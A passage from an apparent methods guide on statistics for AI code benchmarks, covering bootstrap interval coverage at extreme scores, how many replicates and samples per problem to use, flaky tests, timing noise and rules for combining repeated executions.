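The cancellation would also fail on a typical code benchmark. With a ρ of 0.75 and five samples per problem, the two-level bootstrap widens the interval by only about 2.5%, a quarter of the increase needed with 20 problems. The t multiplier and Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval are better choices because their corrections depend on the number of problems, which is the source of the error.

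### Scores near 0% or 100%

When every sample on every problem passes, the bootstrap interval is the single point 1, so it can't contain a true score below 1. With one sample per problem and a true score of θ, a model passes all N problems with probability θ^N, so coverage can't exceed 1 − θ^N, however many bootstrap replicates are used.

| True score | 10 problems | 20 problems | 50 problems | 100 problems |
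|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 95% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

These are upper limits on coverage, and they also apply to true scores of 10%, 5% and 1%. In Anglin's simulations of independent results with a true rate of 95%, the percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true rate 38% of the time with 10 results and 66% with 20. Both figures are close to the limits in the table, so nearly all the misses came from intervals of zero width. The problem can also affect larger benchmarks. A model with a true score of 99% on problems like those in HumanEval would pass all 164 of them about 19% of the time.

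Extra samples help if they can reveal failures that a single sample would miss. Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 95% on every problem. The chance that every sample passes on ten problems falls from 60% with one sample per problem to 13% with four. But if the model always solves 95% of such problems and never solves the rest, extra samples give the same result as the first and the chance stays at 60%.

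Intervals can also miss the true score when the results include some failures. Suppose the true score is 95% on a benchmark of 100 problems. A run with one failure scores 99%, and its percentile interval of 97% to 100% misses the true score. A run with nine failures scores 91%, which is equally far from the true score, but its interval of 85% to 96% contains it. The difference arises because having fewer failures both raises the score and narrows the interval. Anglin found that when percentile intervals for high success rates missed the true rate, they usually lay entirely above it. For a model near the top of a benchmark, intervals that miss therefore tend to overstate its score.

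The intervals in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also contain the true rate less often than claimed when that rate is low. The paper measures the share of programs that an AI auditor flags as faulty in two sets, one of 110 defective programs from 56 problems and one of 150 correct programs from 143 problems. In a simulation that resampled whole problems and assumed a within-problem agreement of 0.5, coverage was near 95% at the rates in the paper's main results, such as 16%, 30% and 48%. At a true rate of 3%, coverage fell to about 80% for the defective set and 89% for the correct set.

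The paper warns that its intervals may be too narrow for rates below about 10%. At a rate of 3%, only about three of 110 programs are flagged, so the bootstrap has very little information about how that number could vary. A 97% pass rate raises the same concern, because equally few programs fail. The number of programs with the rarer outcome is therefore a better warning sign than the size of the benchmark.

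When each problem has one pass/fail result, Wilson and Beta intervals mostly avoid this trouble. In Anglin's simulations, the Wilson interval's coverage was lowest, at 89%, with 11 results and a true rate of 95%. The BCa interval, which corrects the bootstrap for bias and skewness, was still unreliable with fewer than 75 results at the same true rate.

Anglin also proposes adding one invented pass and one invented failure to the data before bootstrap resampling. For ten passes out of ten, this gives an interval of 0.75 to 1.00, close to Wilson's 0.72 to 1.00. Coverage was at least 95% for every sample size from 10 to 250 and every true rate from 50% to 95%. Adding two of each overcorrected, and coverage sometimes fell to 25%. For grouped data, the equivalent is to add one invented problem with one pass and one failure. The whole-person bootstrap in the comparison with 20 people used this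 modification and still had coverage of only 91.7%, so the correction for having few problems is still needed.

When every result is a pass, an analyst can also report a one-sided limit. *DMAIC-Bench* reports an exact lower bound of 86% for a score of 20 out of 20. If the true rate were 86%, the chance of 20 passes in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. This calculation treats the 20 results as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if several of them come from the same case.

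### Why two simulations with 100 problems disagree

Bowyer and colleagues report lower coverage than Indeed does for benchmarks of the same size. With 100 problems and one result each, their 95% intervals from the normal formula covered the true score 92.5% of the time, and their bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Indeed's bootstrap intervals covered it 95.2% of the time with 100 inputs and one run each. Using the formula instead of the bootstrap is unlikely to explain the gap, since the two give nearly identical intervals at this size. ρ can't explain it either, because with one pass/fail result per problem, the distribution of the data doesn't depend on ρ.

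The likely explanation is that the two studies used different true scores. Indeed's was fixed at 70%, while Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true scores evenly between 0% and 100%. On average, a fifth of scores drawn this way lie below 10% or above 90%, where both methods do badly. For each score, Bowyer and colleagues generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems) and used 10,000 bootstrap replicates.

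The effect of zero-width intervals is easy to calculate for this design. Averaged over evenly spread true scores, the chance that all N results are the same is

$$\int_0^1\left(\theta^N+(1-\theta)^N\right)d\theta=\frac{2}{N+1}$$

The interval has zero width in 50% of cases with 3 problems, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. Zero-width intervals therefore account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses at N = 100. With three problems, they limit average coverage to at most 50%, even without other errors.

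Coverage averaged over true scores can be misleading for a particular benchmark. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) gives an example in which coverage is 99% for nine tenths of tasks and 59% for the rest. The average is 95%, but intervals for tasks in the smaller group are very unreliable. Similarly, the average of 92.5% understates coverage for a model that scores about 60% on 100 problems and overstates it for one that scores 98%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested fixed true scores of 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 data sets each, and describe much the same behaviour as in their other tests.

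Their simulation of grouped questions is relevant to benchmarks with several samples per problem or several issues per repository. On small data sets, intervals from both the ordinary formula and the version that allows for grouping contained the true score less often than claimed. Only their hierarchical Beta model had the right coverage at every data set size. In paired comparisons of two models on the same questions, all the non-Bayesian methods again had coverage well below the claimed level on small data sets, except when the two models had equal true scores. In that case, the paired formula and the Bayesian method performed very similarly.

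These results are strong evidence against the standard methods on small benchmarks, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian alternative, because the main simulations favor it by generating data from the same distributions it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true scores. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for independent questions on small data sets, but their coverage stayed close to the target for grouped questions. However, these checks changed the average score and apparently kept the assumed pattern of variation between groups, which the pass rates of a real code model might not follow.

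### The missing simulation for code benchmarks

None of these studies combines few problems, several samples per problem, a high ρ and extreme scores. Zhou and colleagues used realistic values of ρ, but only with 99 problems and models that scored between about 35% and 81%. The DMAIC-Bench simulation has a realistic number of cases for a small benchmark but doesn't concern code generation. Many published intervals come from conditions between those of the two studies, such as those of Mishra and colleagues, who ran four trials on 26 C++ tasks. The t calculation suggests coverage of about 93% for a benchmark of that size, if the scores aren't extreme.

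A better test would start from real pass rates instead of an assumed Beta distribution. Researchers could take a large code benchmark on which a model has produced hundreds of samples per problem and treat those results as the whole population, so the true score is known exactly. They would repeatedly draw small benchmarks from it, with perhaps 10 to 200 problems and one to eight samples per problem, and compute every competing interval on each draw. Using models of different strengths would vary the true score from a few per cent to nearly 100%. Where problems come from shared repositories, the test should also draw whole repositories.

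Such a study should report coverage separately for each combination of settings, because an average could hide failures when the true score is near 0% or 100%. It should also count intervals that fall entirely above the true score separately from those that fall entirely below it. Two thousand draws per setting would be enough to distinguish 93% coverage from 95%, but not 94.5% from 95%.

Benchmark authors can check coverage by simulating their own design, which needs no new model runs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* did this for two candidate 95% intervals for paired differences. They contained the true difference in only 41.6% and 7.5% of simulations, and the paper uses neither.

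## How many bootstrap replicates to draw

For a published 95% percentile interval, 10,000 replicates is a sensible default. On a benchmark of 500 problems, that takes five million random draws, which a laptop finishes in about a second, and it needs no new model runs. More replicates make the interval's limits vary less between runs of the program, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few problems.

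### Simulation error

The lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) separate two sources of error in a bootstrap. Statistical error arises because the observed results only approximate the population they came from. Simulation error arises because the computer draws a limited number of replicates, B. Analysts can make simulation error as small as they like by increasing B.

Model X has only ten problems, so its interval can be computed without simulation error. Ignoring order, there are 92,378 different resamples. A program could go through all of them, weight each by its probability and read off exact percentiles. The interval would still run from roughly 0.31 to 0.79, because its width comes from the ten pass rates. With 100 problems, there are far too many possible resamples to list, so the program draws some at random.

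To see how much a limit depends on that draw, let q be the exact 2.5th percentile, which infinitely many replicates would give. Each replicate falls below q with probability 0.025, so the share of B replicates below q has a standard deviation of √(0.025 × 0.975/B). Dividing by f(q), the density of replicate scores at q, turns this error in a share into an error in the score:

$$\mathrm{SD(limit)}\approx\frac{1}{f(q)}\sqrt{\frac{0.025\times0.975}{B}}$$

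If the replicate scores are roughly normal, f(q) is 0.0584/SE, where SE is the bootstrap standard error. The result is

$$\mathrm{SD(limit)}\approx\frac{2.67\,\mathrm{SE}}{\sqrt B}$$

With a standard error of 3 points, the interval is about 12 points wide, and the simulation error of each limit is about 0.8 points at B = 100, 0.25 at 1,000 and 0.08 at 10,000. Solving the formula for B gives the number of replicates needed for a chosen simulation error, which for 0.1 points is about (2.67 × 3/0.1)², or 6,400.

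An interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side of the score needs only about a quarter as many replicates as a 95% percentile interval to be equally stable. The standard error uses every replicate, while a percentile limit depends mostly on the few in one tail, about 25 when B = 1,000.

The normal formula is less accurate when the replicates are skewed. Hesterberg suggests bootstrapping the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing B values with replacement from the B replicate scores, recomputing the percentile each time, and taking the standard deviation of the results as the simulation error. For the mean of 23 telephone repair times, 10,000 replicates gave an interval of 10.09 to 25.40. The simulation error was 0.066 at the lower limit and 0.141 at the upper limit, where the replicates are sparser. The normal formula gives about 0.106 for both.

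When scores can change only in steps, using too few replicates can shift an interval limit by a whole step. Suppose a model passes 55 of 100 problems with one sample each, so every replicate score is a whole percentage. The exact lower limit is 45%. By the binomial distribution, a run with 1,000 replicates gives a different whole number, usually 44% or 46%, a little over a quarter of the time. With 10,000 replicates, that happens in about one run in fifty.

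### Why the advice ranges from 1,000 to 15,000

The older advice comes from Efron and Tibshirani's 1993 textbook, *An Introduction to the Bootstrap*. According to Hesterberg, they considered 200 replicates, or even 25, enough for a standard error and 1,000 enough for a confidence interval. The manual for the statistics program Stata gives similar figures: 50 to 200 for standard errors and at least 1,000 for percentile intervals. Stata's default is 50, which leaves a simulation error of about 10% in the standard error.

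Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and about 15,000 when accuracy matters. The larger figure comes from requiring a 95% chance that the share of the full bootstrap distribution below the lower limit is within a tenth of its intended 2.5%, that is, between 2.25% and 2.75%:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.025\times0.975}{B}}\le0.0025\quad\Rightarrow\quad B\ge14{,}982$$

At B = 1,000, the same calculation gives a range of about 1.5% to 3.5%, so an interval meant to leave out 2.5% at each end could easily leave out 1.5% at one end and 3.5% at the other.

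The two recommendations differ because they compare simulation error with different quantities. The 1993 advice adds it to the variation between data sets, which would move the lower limit by about one standard error if the study were repeated with new problems. At B = 1,000, simulation error is 0.084 standard errors. Independent errors add as squares, so the total is √(1 + 0.084²) = 1.0036 standard errors, and drawing more replicates could reduce it by less than 0.4%.

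Hesterberg instead treats the data as given, on the grounds that data are valuable and computer time is cheap. Two people analysing the same results shouldn't reach noticeably different answers because their computers drew different random numbers. Andrews and Buchinsky (2000), in *A Three-step Method for Choosing the Number of Bootstrap Repetitions*, had already taken this approach, choosing B to keep the result within a set percentage of the one infinitely many replicates would give.

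In a simulation, *Meta-analysis of median survival times with inverse-variance weighting* (2025) computed standard errors from percentile intervals built with 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 replicates. The results hardly changed, which shows that B matters little by the first standard. But each simulated study had its own patients, so differences between data sets could hide most of the simulation error.

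Hesterberg's standard is better for a published benchmark score because the problems and samples are fixed by the time anyone computes the interval, and a reader who reruns the analysis will see only the simulation error. The older standard suits coverage tests, which average over hundreds of simulated data sets. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* could therefore reasonably use only 600 resamples per data set in its coverage tests.

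An analyst can also set a tolerance relative to the width of the interval. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) allows either limit to move by at most 3% of the width in about 90% of cases. It uses this rule to set the size of the second round of resampling that every replicate needs in a nested bootstrap. For an ordinary percentile interval, the same tolerance would require about 2,000 replicates.

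Nested bootstraps need an extra check on the number of inner samples. Noise from the inner round adds to the spread of the outer replicates, so too few inner samples can widen the interval as well as make its limits unstable. The bootstrap t has this problem when a score has no standard-error formula and an inner bootstrap estimates the standard error instead.

### Few replicates can still give the right coverage

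Using few bootstrap replicates does not necessarily lower coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) shows that as few as 39 can be enough for a two-sided 95% interval, provided the bootstrap approximates the real sampling well.

They treat the study's own error, the observed score minus the true one, as another draw from the distribution that produced the 39 simulated errors. The real error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 40 errors, so it has a 2/40, or 5%, chance of being the smallest or largest. A basic interval built from the smallest and largest simulated errors therefore contains the true score 95% of the time.

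Some programs draw 999 or 9,999 replicates instead of a round number so that the interval's endpoints fall on whole-number ranks. With 9,999 replicates there are 10,000 possible ranks, and 2.5% of them is exactly 250. Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, proved that the bootstrap t keeps its accuracy at any B for which the intended coverage is a multiple of 1/(B + 1). At this size, drawing 9,999 replicates instead of 10,000 makes no practical difference.

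With only 39 replicates, the limits are erratic. If the errors are normal, the interval is on average about 10% wider than with unlimited replicates. With a standard error of 3 points, each limit also has a simulation error of about 1.4 points. Paul and Kuchibhotla say they aren't recommending the smallest possible B. Hesterberg compares using a small B to tossing a coin to choose between a 96% interval and a 94% one, which gives 95% coverage on average but makes the reported limits depend partly on chance.

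### What studies and software use

Most AI evaluations use between 1,000 and 20,000 bootstrap replicates. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models use external software tools, resamples 1,000 tasks 10,000 times. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) uses 1,000 replicates to study how small models respond to changes in wording. The `bootstrap` function in SciPy, a Python library, draws 9,999 by default.

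The last column of the table applies the normal formula to a standard error of 3 points, to put the counts on a common scale. The studies' own standard errors differ.

| Replicates | Used by | Simulation error of each limit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Pulipaka and colleagues; Karmakar and Chatterjee | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | *DualGauge*; Wei and colleagues | 0.11 |
| 9,999 or 10,000 | SciPy; Gu and colleagues; Kwa and colleagues; Bandi and colleagues | 0.08 |
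| 20,000 | *CodeLift*; *VeriContest* | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | Mishra and colleagues | 0.03 |

Few studies report checking whether they drew enough replicates. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) did so for one analysis in *RideWay*, a benchmark of agents that book car rides. They used human preferences to estimate how much worse an extra message to the user is than an extra tool call. The ratio was 2.01, with a 90% interval of 1.40 to 2.96 from 2,500 replicates. The results were unchanged from an earlier run with 500, which they take as evidence that the results were already stable at that count.

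That is reasonable for their conclusion that extra messages cost more, since the lower limit is well above 1, but 500 replicates don't fix the limits to two decimal places. The version of the formula for 90% intervals gives a simulation error of roughly 0.05 in each limit at B = 500, so an exact match would be partly luck. Han and colleagues use 5,000 or 10,000 replicates for other analyses.

### Choosing B and reporting the seed

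The random-number seed is the starting value that determines which resamples the computer draws. Fixing the seed lets anyone with the same data and code reproduce the interval exactly. Karmakar and Chatterjee report a seed of 42 along with the number of replicates. Software doesn't always fix the seed by default. In the statistics program MedCalc, entering 0 requests a random seed, and the *Bootstrapping options* page warns that repeating the procedure can then give different intervals.

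Fixing the seed makes the simulation error reproducible but doesn't reduce it, so the number of replicates, B, still has to be large enough that the choice of seed doesn't matter. A quick check is to run the analysis with two or three seeds and compare the interval limits at the precision the paper will print.

The check matters most when a limit lies close to a value that would change the conclusion, usually zero. Suppose one model leads another by 6 points with a standard error of 3, so the exact lower limit of the 95% interval is 0.12 points. With 1,000 replicates, the estimated limit would fall below zero for about a third of random seeds. With 10,000 replicates this would happen for about 7% of seeds, and with 100,000 for almost none.

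Many results are far from this borderline. The smallest accuracy loss in Karmakar and Chatterjee's main comparison is 6.1 points, with an interval of 3.4 to 8.8. For their 1,000 replicates, the formula gives a simulation error of about 0.12 points, so the lower limit is nearly 30 simulation errors above zero. That many replicates is plenty for deciding whether the loss is real.

When a confidence limit is so close to zero that resampling error could change its sign, the analyst can add more replicates, and SciPy can extend an earlier result this way. The analyst should choose the new total in advance, because adding replicates until the limit crosses zero, or trying seeds until one gives the preferred answer, would bias the result. Even when computed from many replicates, a lower limit of 0.12 is weak evidence of a difference, because a slightly different set of problems could have put it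 below zero.

A large B can also make a small study look more substantial than it is. Mishra and colleagues used 100,000 replicates, the highest count in the table, on only 26 programming tasks. Simulation error in their interval for Synth v1 is about 0.02 tasks, yet the interval is nearly 8 tasks wide. Bandi and colleagues used 10,000 replicates on 1,000 tasks, and their interval for a model scoring 78.2% extends only 2.5 points either side. A label such as "26 tasks, four trials each, 100,000 bootstrap replicates" distinguishes the amount of data from the amount of computation.

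## How many samples per problem and how many executions per sample

Bootstrap replicates take very little computation because they reuse existing results. Samples and executions add new data, but each sample requires a model call and each execution takes computing time. For pass/fail scores, a few samples per problem and one execution of each are usually enough, and any remaining budget is better spent on new problems. A program's running time varies between executions, so benchmarks that compare the speed of individual programs need several executions of each.

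### Three parts of the variance

The within-problem variance has two sources. A model may write better and worse programs for the same problem, and one finished program may pass an execution and fail the next. To separate the two, give every sample its own true pass rate, meaning its chance of passing a single execution. Let σ_b² be the between-problem variance, σ_w² the variance of the true pass rates among samples on the same problem, and σ_e² the execution variance, which is how much results vary between executions of the same sample. If the score is a plain average of all the results, its variance is

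$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NKR}$$

The formula divides the variance from each source by the number of separate draws, which is N for problems, NK for samples and NKR for executions. Adding problems therefore reduces all three terms, while running each sample more times reduces only the execution term.

For example, a benchmark the size of HumanEval, with 164 problems, might have a variance of 0.15 between problems, 0.08 between samples for the same problem, and 0.01 between executions of the same sample. These add up to 0.24, the variance of a single pass/fail result for a model that scores 60%. With five samples per problem and one execution of each, the variance of the score is (0.15 + 0.016 + 0.002)/164 = 0.00102, and the standard error is 3.20 percentage points.

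| Problems (N) | Samples (K) | Executions (R) | Programs to generate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 1 | 1 | 164 | 3.83 |
| 164 | 5 | 1 | 820 | 3.20 |
| 164 | 5 | 3 | 820 | 3.19 |
| 164 | 6 | 1 | 984 | 3.17 |
| 164 | 10 | 1 | 1,640 | 3.11 |
| 164 | unlimited | 1 | unlimited | 3.02 |
| 328 | 1 | 1 | 328 | 2.71 |
| 328 | 5 | 1 | 1,640 | 2.26 |

Tripling the executions lowers the standard error by only 0.01 points. Even unlimited executions of the same five samples would leave it at 3.18, so a sixth sample per problem would lower it more. Doubling the number of problems from 164 to 328 has a much larger effect. One sample per problem on 328 problems gives a smaller standard error than any number of samples on 164.

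Executions are often much cheaper than samples, so they are more worthwhile than they appear in the table. In this example, a second execution reduces the combined variance from samples and executions by about 6%, from 0.09/K to 0.085/K. If the number of problems is fixed, a second execution is worth running when it adds less than about 6% to the cost of a sample. Coding agents may well meet that condition because one attempt can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the gain is still small.

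### What extra samples achieve

Miller works through a case in which the true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-problem variance is then 1/12 and the within-problem variance is 1/6, so relative to one sample per problem, the variance of the score falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1+2/K}{3}$$

Compared with one sample per problem, two samples cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. The reduction approaches two thirds as the number of samples grows, which would narrow the interval by 42%. Miller recommends raising K, the number of samples per problem, until the within-problem variance divided by K is small compared with the between-problem variance, because further samples then have little effect.

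On real code benchmarks, that point can come much sooner. The within-problem variance in Miller's example is twice the between-problem variance, but Zhou and colleagues found a median ratio of only 0.34 on their LeetCode problems. Taking unlimited samples per problem instead of one would narrow the interval by 14% for their median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. Extra samples help little because most models solve most of the problems either every time or never. Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and warn that the gain could be larger at the higher temperatures common in pass@k studies.

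They also work out how many samples to take when new problems cost money. If a verified problem costs c_p and a sample costs c_g, the most precise design for a given budget has

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{\text{within-problem variance}}{\text{between-problem variance}}\times\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

With their pooled ratio of 0.28, five samples per problem are best when a problem costs about 88 times as much as a sample. Misjudging this cost ratio widens the interval only a little. If a problem cost 880 times as much as a sample, the best K would be about 16, but using five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If a problem cost 8.8 times as much, using five would widen it by 9%.

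Zhou and colleagues therefore give a different main reason for taking more than one sample: a single sample per problem can't separate the between-problem variance from the within-problem variance. An analyst needs to separate them to compute an interval for a fixed set of problems or to decide whether more samples are worthwhile. Wang also prefers to report the two variances separately because, unlike the variance of an averaged score, they don't depend on K.

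Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three samples per problem. When they estimated the variance ratio from a pilot on half of their problems, their estimates differed from the ratio on the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. These errors are large relative to the median ratio of 0.34, but even five samples per problem only reduced the error to 0.16. A pilot can show that the within-problem variance is small, but it can't determine the best K precisely.

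Agents can vary more from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in all. The standard deviation of a combination's single-run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best of ten runs typically beats the worst by about three standard deviations, which accounts for the gaps of up to 6 points they found between best and worst runs.

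The model DeepSWE-preview, run with software called R2E-Gym, averaged 34.4% on 500 issues, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This implies a within-problem variance (between attempts on the same issue) of about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, which is about half the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. Going from one run to ten would reduce the standard error for predicting performance on new issues from 2.1 to 1.6 points, or by 26%. The same change would reduce it by about 12% for the median model on the LeetCode problems.

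Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs are needed to compare two agents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point improvement with the same probability takes 36 runs of each. These numbers apply only to the 500 issues in the benchmark, because the standard deviation between runs doesn't include the variation from choosing different issues.

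Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because this can increase the between-problem variance, which extra samples per problem can't reduce. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, with pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it would always give its more likely answer, so every pass rate would become 0 or 1 and the between-problem variance would triple from 1/12 to 1/4.

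Lowering the temperature can also change the score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview with a simpler set of software scored 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 points at both settings, so the lower temperature reduced the score by 11 points without making it more stable.

### Executing the same program again

If a program and its tests are deterministic, a second execution repeats the result of the first. A second execution adds information when a test is flaky. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) call a test flaky if it both passes and fails over repeated executions of the same code, and they count crashes and timeouts as failures. Of the 115 flaky tests they examined, 72 were flaky because they relied on items coming back in an order that the software didn't guarantee.

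Researchers reported in 2024 that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate solution. Some of the inconsistency came from the models' programs. In two issues involving Python sets, which have no fixed order, the reference solutions sorted the items and always passed, while some model-written solutions left them unsorted and passed only when the order happened to match.

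Even that much flakiness would add little to the standard error. A sample's execution variance is largest, at 0.25, when the sample passes half the time. If every sample on 11.3% of the problems passed half the time, the average execution variance would be 0.028, nearly three times the 0.01 in the worked example. With 164 problems and five samples each, running each sample three times instead of once would lower the standard error from 3.24 to 3.20 points.

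In a later audit, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found far fewer unstable results. They reran the tests on finished patches from 1,929 recorded SWE-bench Verified evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. Each patch was tested three times under normal conditions and three times with much less processing power. Under normal conditions, only two patches had both passes and failures, and both were for the same issue. That implies an execution variance of about 0.0003, a thirtieth of the figure in the worked example.

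The two results are not directly comparable, because the 11.3% is a share of problems and the audit counted patches. But the difference is still large, since only one of the audit's 200 issues was unstable. Three executions would miss most rare failures, and all the patches came from one agent working on three repositories, so other benchmarks could be less stable. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Ding and colleagues found that even the reference solution failed once in three runs because of an intermittent crash in the tests of a program called Teleport.

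Benchmark authors can measure execution variance with little extra compute by executing every finished sample a second time and counting how many verdicts change. A sample with true pass rate q gets two different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice its execution variance, so the average execution variance is half the share of verdicts that change. The 0.01 in the worked example corresponds to 2% of verdicts changing, and one rerun of all 820 programs would be enough to show roughly whether the true share is that high. Without a rerun, execution variance is part of the measured within-problem variance. Zhou and colleagues note that this happened in their data, where 7.3% of submissions exceeded a time limit and the verdict on identical code could depend on the judge's timing.

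Finding every flaky test takes far more executions than measuring how much flaky tests affect a score. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) executes tests 10,000 times and still doesn't guarantee catching all the rare failures. A test that fails once in 1,000 executions on average must be executed about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of at least one failure, but alone it would lower a correct program's pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The effect grows with the number of such tests, since a sample normally has to pass all of them. If each of 100 tests failed independently 1% of the time, a correct program would fail 63% of its executions.

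Some researchers screen out flaky tests beforehand. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reran suspicious tests 20 times on the reference patch. A test that fails 5% of the time would pass all 20 runs 36% of the time. Screening on the reference patch also can't detect instability that comes from a model's own program, such as the unsorted sets.

Automatically generated tests need the same checks. In *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?*, Gruber, Scharnböck and colleagues (2023) ran nearly a million tests 200 times each and found that flakiness was at least as common in generated tests as in developer-written ones. Safeguards built into EvoSuite, one of the generators, reduced the number of flaky tests by 71.7%.

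### Timing programs

A deterministic program's running time still varies between runs because the operating system, the processor's caches and other programs affect it. Two benchmarks of code efficiency, EffiBench and Mercury, nevertheless measure each program's running time only once. EvalPerf measures it five times and Enamel six.

Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, tested whether these four benchmarks can detect a faster program. The benchmarks contain 1,538 tasks, each with a standard solution and one that is supposed to be faster. Le and colleagues timed each solution 30 times and compared the two sets of times with a significance test. The supposedly faster solution was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.11%.

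More executions would not have revealed a significant difference in most of the remaining tasks. Le and colleagues inspected 308 of the tasks without a significant difference. In 99 of them, the "faster" program contained no meaningful improvement. The other 209 had changes that could plausibly help, but the test inputs didn't put enough load on the code to show the benefit. When they had language models write more demanding tests, about a quarter of the tasks they retested showed significant improvements, so larger inputs can matter more than repeated executions.

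Newer work generally runs each program several times to measure its speed. *FasterPy* (2025), a framework for speeding up Python code, executes each test case four times and discards the first result, which a cold start can slow down. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) also repeats its timings, and compares solutions only if they solve the same problem in the same language. It excludes LeetCode problems on which fast and slow solutions take nearly the same time, because measurement noise can be larger than the difference. On the remaining LeetCode problems, the slowest model's correct solutions took on average 1.6 times as long as the fastest model's.

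Detecting smaller speedups can take many executions. Suppose a program's running time has a standard deviation of 3% between executions. The calculation that Bjarnason and colleagues use for agent runs gives about 36 executions of each program for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% speedup, and only one for a 20% speedup. The figure of 36 fits the usual recommendation of at least 30, which Le and colleagues cite.

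Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, let the noise determine R. Their benchmark has 102 tasks that ask a model to make a real code base faster or less demanding of memory. They keep repeating a measurement until the 90% confidence interval for its mean is narrow enough relative to the mean. They also repeat the process in several fresh containers, which are isolated software environments, because executions in one container share its memory layout and processor state. If the variance between containers is σ_c² and each of C containers runs the program R times, the variance of the average time is

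$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{CR}$$

A thousand executions in a single container would still leave all of σ_c².

Sarıkayak and colleagues count a speedup only if it is at least twice as large as the noise, and average the improvement over the tasks that qualify. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) applies a similar threshold when choosing its tasks. Such a threshold helps keep noise from being counted as a speedup, but when it is used to score a model, the average leaves out the tasks on which the model had no detectable effect. If a model doubles the speed of five tasks and has no detectable effect on five others, its average speedup is 2 over the qualifying tasks and 1.5 over all ten. Readers therefore need the share of qualifying tasks as well as the average, and Sarıkayak and colleagues report both. A bootstrap of the average should recount the qualifying tasks in every replicate, because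 their number is the denominator and can vary between replicates.

For a model's average speedup, the number of samples usually matters more than the number of timings. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) reports how much the speedup varies between independent attempts by the same model to optimise the same code. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup is 0.41 for OSS-120B and 1.09 for Qwen3.8-27B, so two attempts would typically differ by a factor of about 1.8 for OSS-120B and 4.7 for Qwen3.8-27B. A timing error of a few per cent is small compared with these differences, so an evaluator learns much more from a fourth attempt than from a fourth timing of an existing one.

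### Combining several executions into one result

When a sample is executed several times, the rule for combining the pass/fail results determines what the score measures. The table shows the expected result for two programs, each executed three times.

| Rule | Program that passes 80% of executions | Program that passes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Passes all three | 0.512 | 0.008 |
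| Passes a majority | 0.896 | 0.104 |
| Passes any | 0.992 | 0.488 |

Of these rules, only the mean has an expected value that doesn't depend on R. With five executions, the 80% program would score 0.328 under the "all" rule and 0.942 under the majority rule. Two benchmarks that both require every execution to pass therefore aren't comparable if one uses three executions and the other five. The three-part variance formula also assumes the mean. Under any other rule, the combined verdict is the sample's single result, so the analyst should set R to 1 in the formula.

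The right rule depends on why the results differ. If the program is unreliable, the mean estimates its chance of passing a single execution, and "all" suits software that must work every time. "Any" is reasonable if failures can come only from the testing equipment, such as a lost network connection, and a broken program could never pass by luck. Rerunning failed executions until one passes has the same effect as "any". Both inflate the scores of unreliable programs, since a program that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

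Ding and colleagues took the majority of three executions when comparing new verdicts with recorded ones, so one stray failure couldn't change the outcome. They used a stricter rule to check that a SWE-bench Pro task was still valid, requiring the reference solution to pass every time. A single Teleport crash violated that requirement and made one experiment inconclusive. They suggest testing reference solutions for stability before the main experiment and deciding in advance how to treat intermittent crashes.

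The choice also matters for repeated samples. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt. Over the same attempts, its chance of solving an issue at least once in five tries was 52.9%, which is the relevant figure for a user who can check and retry. Its chance of solving an issue all five times was 15.5%, which is more relevant if the user needs consistent results.

### Keeping executions with their problem

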